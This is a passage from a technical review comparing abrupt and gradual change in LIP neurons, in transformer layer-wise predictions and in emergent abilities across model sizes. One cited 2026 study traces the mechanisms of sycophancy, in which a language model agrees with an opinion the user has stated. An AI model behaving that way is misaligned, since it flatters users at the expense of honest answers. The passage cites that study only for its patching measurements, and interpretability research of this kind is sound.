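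Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, tested this with the original code. They simulated 32 data sets from the ramping model, and the comparison correctly identified 31 of them. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the simulated rates, the comparison strongly favoured stepping, even though the underlying process was still a random walk with drift. The results from real neurons were consistent with this. The comparison favoured ramping for 5 of the 9 neurons with a low level under 2 spikes per second, but for only 4 of the other 31.

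The usual check on a model comparison is to simulate data from each model and see whether the procedure recovers the right one. Latimer and colleagues' procedure could pass this check because the simulated ramps never contained the late spikes that biased the result in real data. A comparison ranks only the models it includes, so if one of them is a poor version of its hypothesis, its poor fit is weak evidence against that hypothesis. Zylberberg and Shadlen showed that the original result was biased, but they did not fit a corrected ramping model, so they did not establish that the neurons ramped.

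Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) revised the stepping and ramping models in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*. When they allowed more realistic spiking in both models, stepping still described more neurons. They then gave the ramping model a non-zero baseline and a more flexible relation between the hidden process and the firing rate, and it described roughly as many neurons as stepping did. For many neurons, though, the fitted random walk was so variable that it could move far in a short time and no longer differed much from a process with jumps. They concluded that the two categories may be less distinct than their names imply.

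The spread test also has a history in this dispute. Churchland, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Variance as a Signature of Neural Computations during Decision Making*, had to remove the irregularity of spiking before they could see how much the underlying rates varied between trials. They used the fact that

total variance = variance of the underlying rates + average variance due to spiking.

They assumed that the variance due to spiking was proportional to the mean count. For each neuron, they chose the largest constant of proportionality that kept the remaining variance from going negative. This remaining variance grew linearly during the decision, as a random walk predicts. Ramps with a different random slope on each trial would have made it grow with the square of time.

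Zylberberg and Shadlen then tested steps directly. For trials that ended in a choice of the neuron's own target, they mixed spike counts from the start and end of the decision in whatever proportion matched the observed mean. As in population A, every trial was in either a low or a high state. The mixture had more variance than the real neurons, so they rejected it (p < 0.002). This result seems to contradict Latimer and colleagues, whose stepping model matched the variance better than their ramping model did. Zylberberg and Shadlen attribute that advantage to the ramping model's lack of a lower plateau. To produce a plateau on average, the ramping model had to mix very low and very high rates, which inflated its variance.

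In a later paper, *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once and combined their activity into one signal for each decision. On single trials the signal meandered, and its variance grew over time, though more slowly at later times than in an unbounded random walk. The correlations between earlier and later values closely matched those of a random walk. This is the strongest evidence so far that the population as a whole does not jump during a decision.

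A signal combined across neurons is itself an average, so it does not fully settle what single neurons do. Latimer and colleagues noted that neurons could step at different times within one trial while the population ramped. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* discusses this possibility and explores stepping and ramping in a simulated circuit. The same problem arises in transformers, because the curve for one token sums the contributions of many attention heads and feed-forward units. A ramp in that curve could consist of abrupt contributions from different components at different layers.

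Comparisons of step and ramp fits to layer curves should use a realistic model of each hypothesis. Suppose a token's value drifts from 0 to 0.2, jumps to 0.8 within one layer, and then drifts to 1. A step model with flat levels may fit worse than a sigmoid because of the drift, even though most of the change was abrupt. Letting the levels slope would fix this. Simulated curves used to test the fitting method should also include the drift, unequal end levels and correlated errors of real curves. Otherwise, the method could pass the test but fail on real curves.

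### Interventions on single examples

The tests so far only describe how a measurement changes. Intervening in the forward pass can show when the information that determines the answer is in place, without relying on a lens.

Take two prompts that call for different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". Let d be the final logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". Run the Colosseum prompt, but after layer ℓ replace the vector at the last position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. Then let the remaining layers run as usual and record d(ℓ). On a scale set by the two unaltered runs, the effect is

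c(ℓ) = (d(ℓ) − d_Rome) / (d_Paris − d_Rome).

Repeating this for every layer gives a curve for one pair of prompts. It starts at 0, because the last token is "of" in both prompts, and ends at 1, because after the last layer the patched vector alone determines the output. If c rises from near 0 to near 1 within one layer, the last position acquired the decisive information in that layer. Gupta and colleagues' swap between a multiple-choice task and a sentiment task works similarly. Plotting a logit difference separately for each of their questions would show whether the change is abrupt in single examples.

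A sharp rise in c can still come from a gradual build-up. Later layers may amplify a small advantage into a full one, so that the patch has little effect until the advantage passes some level and then has nearly its full effect. One can check for this by patching in a blend,

(1 − a) · h_Rome + a · h_Paris,

and increasing a from 0 to 1 at a fixed layer. If d rises roughly in proportion to a, the later layers are not acting as a threshold. If it jumps at some value of a, the step in c may belong to the later layers' response and not to the vector being patched.

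The result also depends on which position is patched. Earlier layers can build up information slowly at "Tower" before attention moves it to the last token in a single layer. Patching the last position would then show a step, even though the information built up gradually at "Tower". Patching several positions, one at a time, helps to distinguish information arriving at a position from information being built there. A patched vector can also combine with the rest of the prompt in a way that never occurs in ordinary use, and the resulting damage may look like a transition.

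In an ordinary transformer, early exit at a given layer produces exactly the same prediction as the logit lens at that layer, so it adds no independent evidence about when a prediction forms.

Deleting layers can distinguish steps from ramps if researchers record the drop in score for each token, not just the mean drop, which is the same for A and B. If no later layer compensates, deleting layer 16 lowers the final score by 1 for 100 tokens of A and leaves the other 700 unchanged, while all 800 tokens of B lose 1/8. The variance of the drop across tokens is therefore 0.11 in A and zero in B. If later layers do compensate, they may completely offset the loss of a large contribution, so a token whose score doesn't drop after any deletion may still have changed in one step.

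## What measurements on single tokens and prompts have found

Studies of single tokens and prompts can show that examples change at different layers, that each example changes abruptly, or that many examples change together. None of these findings implies the others. Tokens in ordinary text clearly settle at widely different layers, but in multiple-choice and short factual questions, many examples change at about the same layer. There is less evidence on whether each example changes abruptly, because most studies record which token ranks first but not how far ahead it is.

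### Differences in timing

Lioubashevski and colleagues applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens of news text in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. In one passage, the model predicts "artist" after two different words. The prediction settles at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". Such pairs were common enough that the researchers collected 200 of them from only five texts for a later experiment. Both positions in a pair had the same final prediction and were within 40 tokens of each other, but their settling layers differed by at least 10.

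Part of the variation follows word class. Gupta and colleagues gave each model 100,000 text prefixes per class of predicted word and used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the model's final prediction ranked top. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, both with 32 layers, this happened at around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. A sample with equal numbers from the two groups would have a standard deviation of at least 7.5 layers, even if all tokens within a group reached the top rank at the same layer.

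Some of the early hits are probably lucky guesses, because the tuned lens tends to predict very common words in the first layers. To check whether the lens's training caused this, Gupta and colleagues cut the weight of "the" in training by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers, so the tendency seems to come from the vectors themselves. A lucky guess may not stay in first place, so the last time the token reaches first place is a better estimate of τ than the first time. With that measure, function words still came before content words.

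In *LayerLens*, Rathi (2026) reports a similar order for Qwen3-0.6B under the plain logit lens. Conjunctions settle at layer 21.9 on average and proper nouns at layer 27.9 of 28. Rathi defines the settling layer as the first at which the rank of the correct next word stays exactly the same for five layers, and assigns the final layer to words that never meet this criterion. If the layer counted is the first of the five, it can be no later than layer 24, so a mean of 27.9 implies that fewer than one proper noun in twenty ever reached a stable rank. The gap between conjunctions and proper nouns may therefore reflect how often their ranks become stable more than when they do.

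Timing also varies within a single answer. When Pythia-6.9B correctly completed a factual prompt with a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. These averages come from different sets of prompts (409, 846 and 924 respectively) because Gupta and colleagues kept only correct answers. The model presumably gets the first token right mainly on easier facts, so this selection probably makes the difference look smaller than it is.

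The choice of which answers to include matters more when comparing short answers with long ones. Among correct answers in Pythia-6.9B, one-token answers first ranked top at around layer 15, while the first token of a longer answer did so at around layer 25. Among wrong answers, longer answers did not need more layers than one-token answers.

Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, gave a model several documents and a question that one of them answered. The correct token often ranked first some layers before it settled there. The gap was widest when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt.

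### Does settling flip a switch?

Lioubashevski and colleagues also propose that the model switches abruptly from choosing its top token to choosing the second, and then the third, with each switch at a settling layer. They argue that this challenges the idea that layers refine a prediction gradually. Their evidence comes from the order in which tokens settle, a classifier and an intervention.

The top-ranked tokens tend to settle in order. For each position, the researchers compared the settling layers of up to five top tokens, counting ties as failures. The average rank correlation was 0.187, so about 59% of pairs were in the expected order. But in an untrained GPT2-XL, the correlation was 0.082, or 54% of pairs.

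An untrained network has learned no tasks, so at least part of the order must have another cause. One possible cause is the spacing of the logits. When tens of thousands of scores follow a normal distribution, the highest ones lie furthest apart. On average, the gap between the first and second scores is about twice the gap between the second and third, and three times the gap between the third and fourth. A small late update is therefore less likely to displace the top token than to swap two lower ones.

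The classifier has the same problem. The researchers labelled each layer's vector with a task number, which was 1 up to the layer where the top token settled, 2 from there until the second token settled, and so on. They trained a logistic regression to predict this number from the vector, balancing the layers so that it could not predict the number from depth alone.

| Network | Accuracy | Chance | Share of the distance from chance to 100% |
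| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL, trained | 91.4% | 20% | 89% |
| GPT2-XL, untrained | 86.1% | 33.3% | 79% |
| Vision transformer, trained | 63.8% | 20% | 55% |
| Whisper (speech), trained | 52.7% | 25% | 37% |

The classifier is more accurate on the untrained network than on two of the three trained ones, so high accuracy is not evidence of a learned switch. The classifier may be detecting any property that changes around the settling layer, such as how far the top token leads.

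The intervention could in principle provide better evidence because it changes the computation. In the "artist" example, Lioubashevski and colleagues copied the vector at "wanted" after layer 25 and used it as the input to layer 26 at "the". The prediction at "the" then settled at layer 26 instead of layer 40. Across the 200 pairs, the prediction usually settled at once if the copied vector came from the settling layer or later, but almost never if it came from an earlier layer. The researchers take this sudden change as evidence that a switch turns on at the settling layer.

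However, the copy replaces the whole vector, including whatever makes "artist" the top prediction, so a gradual change across layers would produce a similar plot. In the earlier example, a token's logit gap starts at −4 and grows by 0.25 per layer. If the copied vector comes from layer 20, the gap is already positive and stays positive, so the prediction settles immediately. If it comes from layer 12, the gap is still −1 and takes five more layers to become positive. As the source layer increases, the success rate jumps from 0 to 100% within one layer, although every layer contributes equally.

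The experiment shows that layers 26 to 40 at "the" would have left "artist" in first place if it had been there earlier. The prediction at "the" therefore settled late because of what the token's vector contained, not because of a fixed schedule of layers. This supports the claim that examples change at different layers, but not the claim that they change abruptly.

To isolate a switch, researchers would have to copy only the part of the vector that does not affect the leading tokens' logits and check whether the prediction still becomes fixed. They could also repeat the original intervention on the untrained network. If the same sudden change appeared there, the change would not require a learned switch.

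### Late settling after a gradual approach

Hu followed the tokens that six open models generated from nine prompts. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. Repetition may explain some of this range, because tokens in a loop are easy to predict and may settle early. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model not trained further after pretraining, fell into a loop in one run and used 45 different tokens in 2,048 positions.

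Hu also plotted the mean divergence from the final distribution in gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, and it falls gradually with depth. In gpt-oss-20B, the top prediction settles in the first three quarters of the network for only 15% of tokens. If each token's divergence changed only when its top prediction settled, the mean would stay nearly flat over that stretch, unless those few tokens had exceptionally large divergences. It falls gradually instead, so for many tokens the distribution probably moves towards its final form well before the top prediction settles.

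Entropy shows a similar order of events. In single tokens it rises and then falls, and most of the fall comes in the middle of the network, before the top token settles. For the same two models, Hu rescaled the falling part of each token's curve and found that a shared logistic curve explained a median of about 91% of the variation.

This is one of the few published fits to single-token curves, but the rescaling removes the width of the fall, which distinguishes steps from ramps. A fall over two layers and one over twenty can both match the common curve once they are rescaled to the same width. The distribution of fitted widths would show how abrupt the changes were. The early part of the curves is also less reliable, because Hu calculated entropy from only the 256 most likely tokens, which caps it at 8 bits however widely a layer spreads its probability over the rest of the vocabulary.

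### The hard decision layer

*The Hard Decision Layer* makes the strong claim that examples change together. It tested four models on 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. At every layer, it used the logit lens to rank the four answer letters against one another. The "hard decision layer" is the layer where the average rank of the model's eventual answer improves most.

In Qwen3-4B, on a set of science questions called QASC, this rank went from 2.31 ± 1.09 at layer 24 to 1.04 ± 0.20 at layer 25, where the second number is the standard deviation over questions. Ranks are whole numbers from 1 to 4, so the mean and standard deviation limit how many questions can have each rank. A mean of 1.04 over 100 questions leaves four places to share out in total. At most four questions can therefore have a rank below first, and a standard deviation of 0.20 fits exactly four in second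 place. The same arithmetic gives a range for the other models:

| Model | Layer | Rank before | Rank at the layer | Questions with the final answer on top before | Questions with the final answer on top at the layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 25 of 36 | 2.31 ± 1.09 | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 22–39 | 96 |
| Llama | 18 of 32 | 2.35 ± 1.01 | 1.42 ± 0.62 | 15–35 | 63–65 |
| Granite | 32 of 40 | 2.41 ± 1.21 | 1.56 ± 0.88 | 27–40 | 62–70 |
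| Mistral | 20 of 32 | 1.86 ± 0.96 | 1.32 ± 0.72 | 41–54 | 78–83 |

In Qwen, at least 57 of the 100 questions must have switched to their final answer at the same layer. This is good evidence that they changed together, because it is based on how the individual questions can be distributed and not only on a steep average. In the other models, the guaranteed minimum is between 22 and 28. For more than a third of Llama's questions, the final answer was not yet ranked first at the supposed decision layer, so a single point of commitment describes Qwen much better than Llama.

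The decision layer is also less fixed than the paper suggests. Qwen's was layer 25 on all four datasets, even when questions had three or five options. But on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Llama's moved from layer 18 to 23 and Granite's from 32 to 33. Llama's final accuracy on those questions was only 32%, little better than guessing among four options. Its rank improved by 0.53 at layer 23, compared with 0.93 at layer 18 on QASC. After Llama was fine-tuned on similar questions, its decision layer for SuperGPQA moved to 18. The decision layer is defined as the one with the steepest improvement, so the method always finds one, even when no layer clearly stands out.

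Part of the sharpness comes from the answer format, because the labels affect how closely the answers to different questions change together. Qwen's accuracy on QASC rose from 70% at layer 25 to 72% at the end with the letters A to D, and from 57% to 77% with Roman numerals on the same questions.

Even Qwen's result could come from a gradual change in the logits. Suppose the four options are tied through layer 24, apart from tiny random differences, and from layer 25 on the eventual winner gains half a logit on its rivals per layer. Its average rank would drop from about 2.5 to 1 at layer 25, but it would gain only a twelfth of its final lead at that layer. This is a realistic possibility because Qwen's average rank before the change, 2.31, is not far from the 2.5 expected of a random order.

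In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored similar questions with a continuous metric, the correct option's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong options. They averaged it over questions and placed the transition where the average crosses zero, at layer 18 in Llama3-8B, 19 in Llama2-7B and 30 in Qwen3-4B. They call the transition sharp and say decisions do not form gradually.

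A zero crossing is a threshold, so it looks sharp even when the average rises slowly. A negative starting value doesn't mean much either, because even if the four logits were random, the correct one would trail the best of the other three by about 0.85 standard deviations on average.

Their deletion experiment is more informative. When they removed layer 17 from Llama3-8B, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, was 47%, compared with 72% when they removed layer 19. Removing layer 17 was also clearly worse on three other benchmarks whose questions usually have four options, but no worse on three benchmarks with two options. Many four-option questions therefore seem to depend on the same layer, which supports the claim that they change together. Measuring the damage on each question would show whether a few depend on layer 17 completely or most depend on it a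 little.

### A patching curve as a distribution of switching layers

When Gupta and colleagues copied vectors from a sentiment task into multiple-choice questions, they plotted, for each layer, the percentage of prompts for which the model answered with a letter, a sentiment word or neither. Let λ_i be the earliest layer at which the copied vector makes prompt i produce a sentiment word. If the prompt also does so at every later layer, then

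share of sentiment answers at layer ℓ = share of prompts with λ_i ≤ ℓ.

This curve is the same running count as before, but of switching layers instead of transition layers, so its width is the spread of the switching layers. It can't show how gradually the copied vector gains influence within one prompt, because each answer falls into a single category.

The "neither" category can be used to calculate the average width of single prompts' transitions. Suppose that, as the copying layer moves deeper, each prompt goes from letters through "neither" to sentiment words. The width of a prompt's transition is the number of layers it spends in "neither", and the average width over prompts equals the sum of the "neither" shares over all layers. If the share is 20% at five layers and zero elsewhere, the average width is one layer. This sum doesn't depend on how much the switching layers differ between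 prompts, so it separates the width of single transitions from the spread in their timing.

Gupta and colleagues also used the tuned lens to estimate the border as the first layer where the top four tokens are the four answer letters (or the top two are the two sentiment words). The average of these layers matched the patching result in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. In Llama3-8B the average was too late, because "neutral" or a lowercase letter sometimes ranked among the top tokens. The rule requires every option to pass a threshold, so one late option can delay the estimate by many layers.

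### Continuous metrics on single prompts

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) comes closer to measuring abruptness directly. Sycophancy here means agreeing with an opinion the user has stated. To find where models retrieve an answer when the user states no opinion, the researchers patched the residual stream between plain prompts and versions with swapped answer labels. They measured the effect as a normalised logit difference, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete effect.

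The median over prompts stayed near zero through the early layers, then rose above 0.66 within two layers of a "critical layer" (layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, 17 in Mistral-7B and 27 in Gemma-2-9B). No individual prompt had reached 0.5 by the critical layer. At least half of the prompts must therefore have gone from below 0.5 to above 0.66 within two layers, which is strong evidence that they changed together.

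The evidence for abruptness is good but incomplete. The median was below 0.1 at the critical layer, which suggests that a typical prompt's value rose by more than half the scale in two layers. But the prompts with low values at the critical layer may not be the ones with high values two layers later. Measuring the largest two-layer rise in each prompt would settle this. Ruling out amplification by later layers would also require a test with blended vectors.

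*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) compared a threshold metric with a continuous one on the same data. Rana asked four models 2,256 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of, and recorded the vector at the last position of the prompt after every layer. For each answer, Rana averaged the vectors of the questions that received it into a "centroid". The threshold metric is the share of separate test questions whose vector lies nearest to the centroid of the model's own answer.

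In Llama-3.1-8B, this share rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, so at least 39% of the questions changed at the same layer. The other three models had jumps of 39 to 48 percentage points. Combining different kinds of answer hides some variation, since the jump was 41 to 52 points for countries, cities and languages but only 7 to 19 for sports.

The continuous metric, tightness, measures the distance between centroids relative to the scatter of questions around them. It also rose fastest around the jump, but the two layer steps there contributed only 16–32% of its total rise on a logarithmic scale, compared with the 5–13% expected from two steps if the rise were even. Tightness then kept rising for about ten layers. The same change therefore looks abrupt on one metric but only moderately concentrated on the other.

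Even the slow tightening after the jump is ambiguous, because tightness is pooled across questions. All questions may drift towards their centroids, or a minority may jump later. At least some arrive later, since the share of questions nearest to the right centroid in Llama-3.1-8B eventually reached 94%. Plotting each question's distance from its centroid by layer would distinguish the two possibilities.

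Rana also took questions that the models had answered wrongly and shifted their vectors from the wrong answer's centroid towards the right one's. This corrected at most 1% of answers before the jump. After the jump, the share corrected grew with depth, reaching 83–97% at 90% of the way through the network. The shifts also grew with depth, but this does not fully explain the change, because half-size shifts made soon after the jump corrected 4–16% of answers, although they were about as large as the full shifts that had failed before it.

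One possible reason, which Rana did not test, is that the answer reaches the last position only at the jump and overwrites whatever was there. In that case, the model could still have built up the answer slowly at earlier positions. A transfer within one layer could also explain why so many questions change together, because the questions have the same form and need the answer at the same place, unlike positions in ordinary text.

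Four studies place the change in nearly the same part of two closely related models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which both have 32 layers:

| Study | Measurement | Layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rana | Jump in the share of questions nearest to their own answer's centroid | 15 |
| *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* | Steep rise in the effect of patching | 17–18 |
| *The Hard Decision Layer* | Steepest improvement in the rank of the final answer | 18 (23 on SuperGPQA) |
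| Shi and colleagues | Mean logit margin crosses zero | 18 |

The agreement makes it unlikely that the change is an artefact of one metric. But all four studies used questions with a small set of possible answers and measured the model just before it answered, so the result may not extend to other text.

A prediction can also keep changing after its top token has settled. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B with different amounts of post-training. The top token settled at similar layers across versions, but in the versions trained to follow instructions, its lead over the second token rose sharply in the last two to four layers.

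Averaging can make a single layer's update look closer to an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) than it is at individual positions. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) averaged the vectors of all positions with the same next token and fitted an affine map to each layer's effect. The map missed 3% of the change in these averages but 17% of the change at individual positions.

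*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (2026) measures abruptness within each example. It studies a model that applies the same layers repeatedly, so its curves run over repetitions, not different layers. The metric is the correct token's logit minus its strongest rival's. In all 274 eligible examples, this margin was negative just before the correct token took first place and positive just after. The paper notes that this is true by definition and that only the size of the change is informative, so it compares that change with the margin's changes at every other step of the same example.

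This is a better comparison than one between examples, but it is still biased towards finding a jump. Large steps are more likely to cross zero, so the step at the crossing tends to be large. If the steps were random draws from a normal distribution, those that crossed zero would be about 1.6 times as large as the average step. A ratio somewhat above 1 is therefore weak evidence of a special event. Simulated curves with the same typical step size would show how large the ratio must be to count as stronger evidence.

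## The dispute over whether emergent abilities are a mirage

Researchers have had a similar argument since 2022 about language models of different sizes. They plot test scores against model size, rather than a measurement against layer number, and on some tests the curve stays flat and then rises steeply. They disagree about whether the rise comes from the models or from how the tests are scored.

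*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In the GPT-3 family, three-digit addition and subtraction emerged at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit addition and subtraction at 175 billion. The size at which an ability emerges also depends on how developers train the model. On MMLU, a set of exam questions covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 rose clearly above chance at 175 billion parameters, but the later Chinchilla did so at 70 billion.

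### How smooth progress can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that abilities can appear to emerge suddenly without any sudden change in the models. Average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as models grow, so the paper assumes that p, the probability of getting one token of an answer right, rises smoothly too. But many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If the answer has k tokens and the errors are independent, the probability of a correct answer is p^k. When p^k is very low, a model will probably score zero on a small test set.

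For an answer of ten tokens:

| Probability of each correct token (p) | Probability of a correct answer (p^10) | Expected correct answers out of 100 | Average number of wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.5 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 11 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49. At p = 0.5, the model has a 91% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, so it seems unable to do the task. The average number of wrong tokens, k(1 − p), falls in proportion to the rise in p.

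Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the argument with a power law, in which N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is a negative number:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α).

Raising this to the power k gives

p^k = exp(−k · (N/c)^α) = exp(−(N/c′)^α), where c′ = c · k^(1/|α|).

This is the same curve with a different constant. On the usual logarithmic size axis, a longer answer shifts the rise towards larger models without making it steeper. If α is −1, getting the same score on a ten-token answer as on a one-token answer takes a model ten times as large. The curve for p looks gentler only because the models tested are already near the top of it. The steepness depends on α, which sets how fast the model's error on the task falls as size increases. Raising the score from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold increase in size if α is −1, and a nearly 500-fold increase if it is −0.5.

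A well-known example fits this formula well. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites results on three-digit addition in which accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Solving for α gives about −0.8 between the first two models and −0.9 between the last two, a difference that rounding in the percentages could explain. Extrapolating from the two smaller models predicts 72% for the largest, or 60% to 83% once we allow for rounding. Three points can't establish a power law, and this prediction was made with hindsight, but the jump to 80% doesn't require a break in the trend.

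### Tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply at the largest size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer. On this metric, the improvement looked smooth. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^k implies.

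Berti and colleagues find this less convincing. They point out that the curves have irregularities, and that edit distance is a strange measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724, an answer of 2724 is off by 7,000 but has only one wrong digit. They also note that accuracy still rises from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size, and that a logarithmic axis makes this look less dramatic. But the formula predicts such a rise, so the rise does not count against it. The small number of models is a bigger limitation. The largest of the four is 26 times the size of the next largest, so the data could miss a jump between them.

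The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If emergence came from the models, it should appear under all reasonable metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible cases under at most 5 of 39 metrics. In a separate list of cases that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% used either exact string match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This percentage of cases is hard to interpret without knowing how common the two metrics are in BIG-Bench, because widely used metrics would account for many cases even if the choice of metric made no difference.

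The first count also depends on a strict cut-off, since it included only cases with an emergence score above 100. The score divides the gap between the best and worst results by a typical change between neighbouring model sizes. Berti and colleagues object to this cut-off. Four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score only 8.5. The objection doesn't affect the hand-compiled list, which used no such cut-off.

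For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models. Small networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly as they grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when a set of images counted as correct only if every image was classified correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create apparent emergence, but not that it did so in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not rule out real emergent abilities.

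### Does a better metric make the jump unimportant?

Wei and colleagues had already made part of this argument in the 2022 paper. They warned that exact match can make small improvements look like emergence, and found that the models' error on the target answers fell even while their scores stayed near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. However, multiple-choice accuracy also has a threshold, since the correct option gets no credit until the model ranks it first.

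Jason Wei defended exact match in a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, because it measures what users want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, he argued, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He accepted that a smoother metric would be valuable if it predicted when exact-match scores would rise, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a related point in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory. An athlete's jump height may improve steadily in training, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks require a long series of steps like this, and failing one can ruin the result. Even if performance on each step improves predictably, nobody may know in advance which steps a new task requires. A sudden rise in success on the task could therefore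 be an artefact in one sense and still be hard to predict.

These replies are about what is worth measuring, and they are compatible with a smooth underlying change. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to satisfy both sides by keeping the pass-or-fail score but measuring it much more finely. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one passes. If the first correct answer comes on the 20,000th attempt, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000. One such estimate is very noisy, but averaging over questions reduces the noise.

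They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the performance of the largest. Their headline result, the best of four predictions, was on a set of programming problems, where they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and measured 5.990%, an error of 0.05%. The error was 2.9% on the same problems with a different series of models, 1.7% on questions about dates, and 19% on guessing films from emojis. Even the worst of these is impressive for a task on which ordinary tests would score small models at zero. The results also partly answer Wei, although the largest model was tiny by present standards. The method does not work for multiple-choice questions, where guessing hides small improvements.

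Finer measurement also allows a test of the power-law explanation itself. Taking logarithms twice turns the formula into a straight line:

log(−log p^k) = α · log N + constant.

If performance improves faster than the formula allows, the line bends downwards. Hu and colleagues found this on five of eight tasks that require learning an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, and called it accelerated emergence. They also proved that a chain of steps can't explain it if each step follows the power law at its own rate, because the slowest step increasingly limits performance on the whole task and the line bends upwards. Barak's hurdles can therefore explain why success comes late, but not this acceleration.

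Hu and colleagues propose instead that the model has several ways of solving the task, and that one that improves faster eventually takes over. A curve based on two such mechanisms fits better than a straight line, but it has more free parameters. They describe their test of this hypothesis as superficial, but the simple power law fails on these tasks whether or not the hypothesis is correct.

### Jumps on continuous metrics

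Some jumps in performance remain even when the metric has no threshold, which challenges the mirage argument more directly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots performance against training loss, the model's average error in predicting its training text. The paper covers three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each tested at many points during training. On 8 of 12 datasets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of math word problems, it stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size.

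On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the probability of the correct option also started to rise at about that point. This probability is a continuous metric, so a scoring threshold can't explain the flat stretch before the rise. Performance then climbed gradually rather than jumping. This is good evidence that early results can fail to predict later ones, but weaker evidence that the ability appears suddenly.

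Du and colleagues also dispute Schaeffer and colleagues' report that jumps in the performance of LaMDA, a family of Google models, disappeared under the Brier score. This score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that always chooses A with certainty has an average score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so small models may improve merely by becoming less overconfident. Du and colleagues conclude that only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing, but this depends on their guess about how the published scores were scaled.

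Another exception is the sharp bend Wei shows in the error on transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet. Berti and colleagues describe a further exception from Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, the models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Memorisation rose sharply as this share or the model size increased, and these transitions also appeared in the validation loss, a continuous metric. This is stronger evidence than a jump on a benchmark, because the researchers controlled what the models had to learn.

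Even a continuous metric can hide progress when it averages over questions of different difficulty. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions, which they divided into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. Below the emergence threshold, these changes roughly cancelled out. Above it, both groups improved and the average rose steeply. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends checking easy and hard questions separately before claiming emergence.

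One of the hard questions is about where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, compared with 29% for the option that would be correct without "doesn't". A model that has learned the physics but not how to handle negation could well do worse than one that has learned neither.

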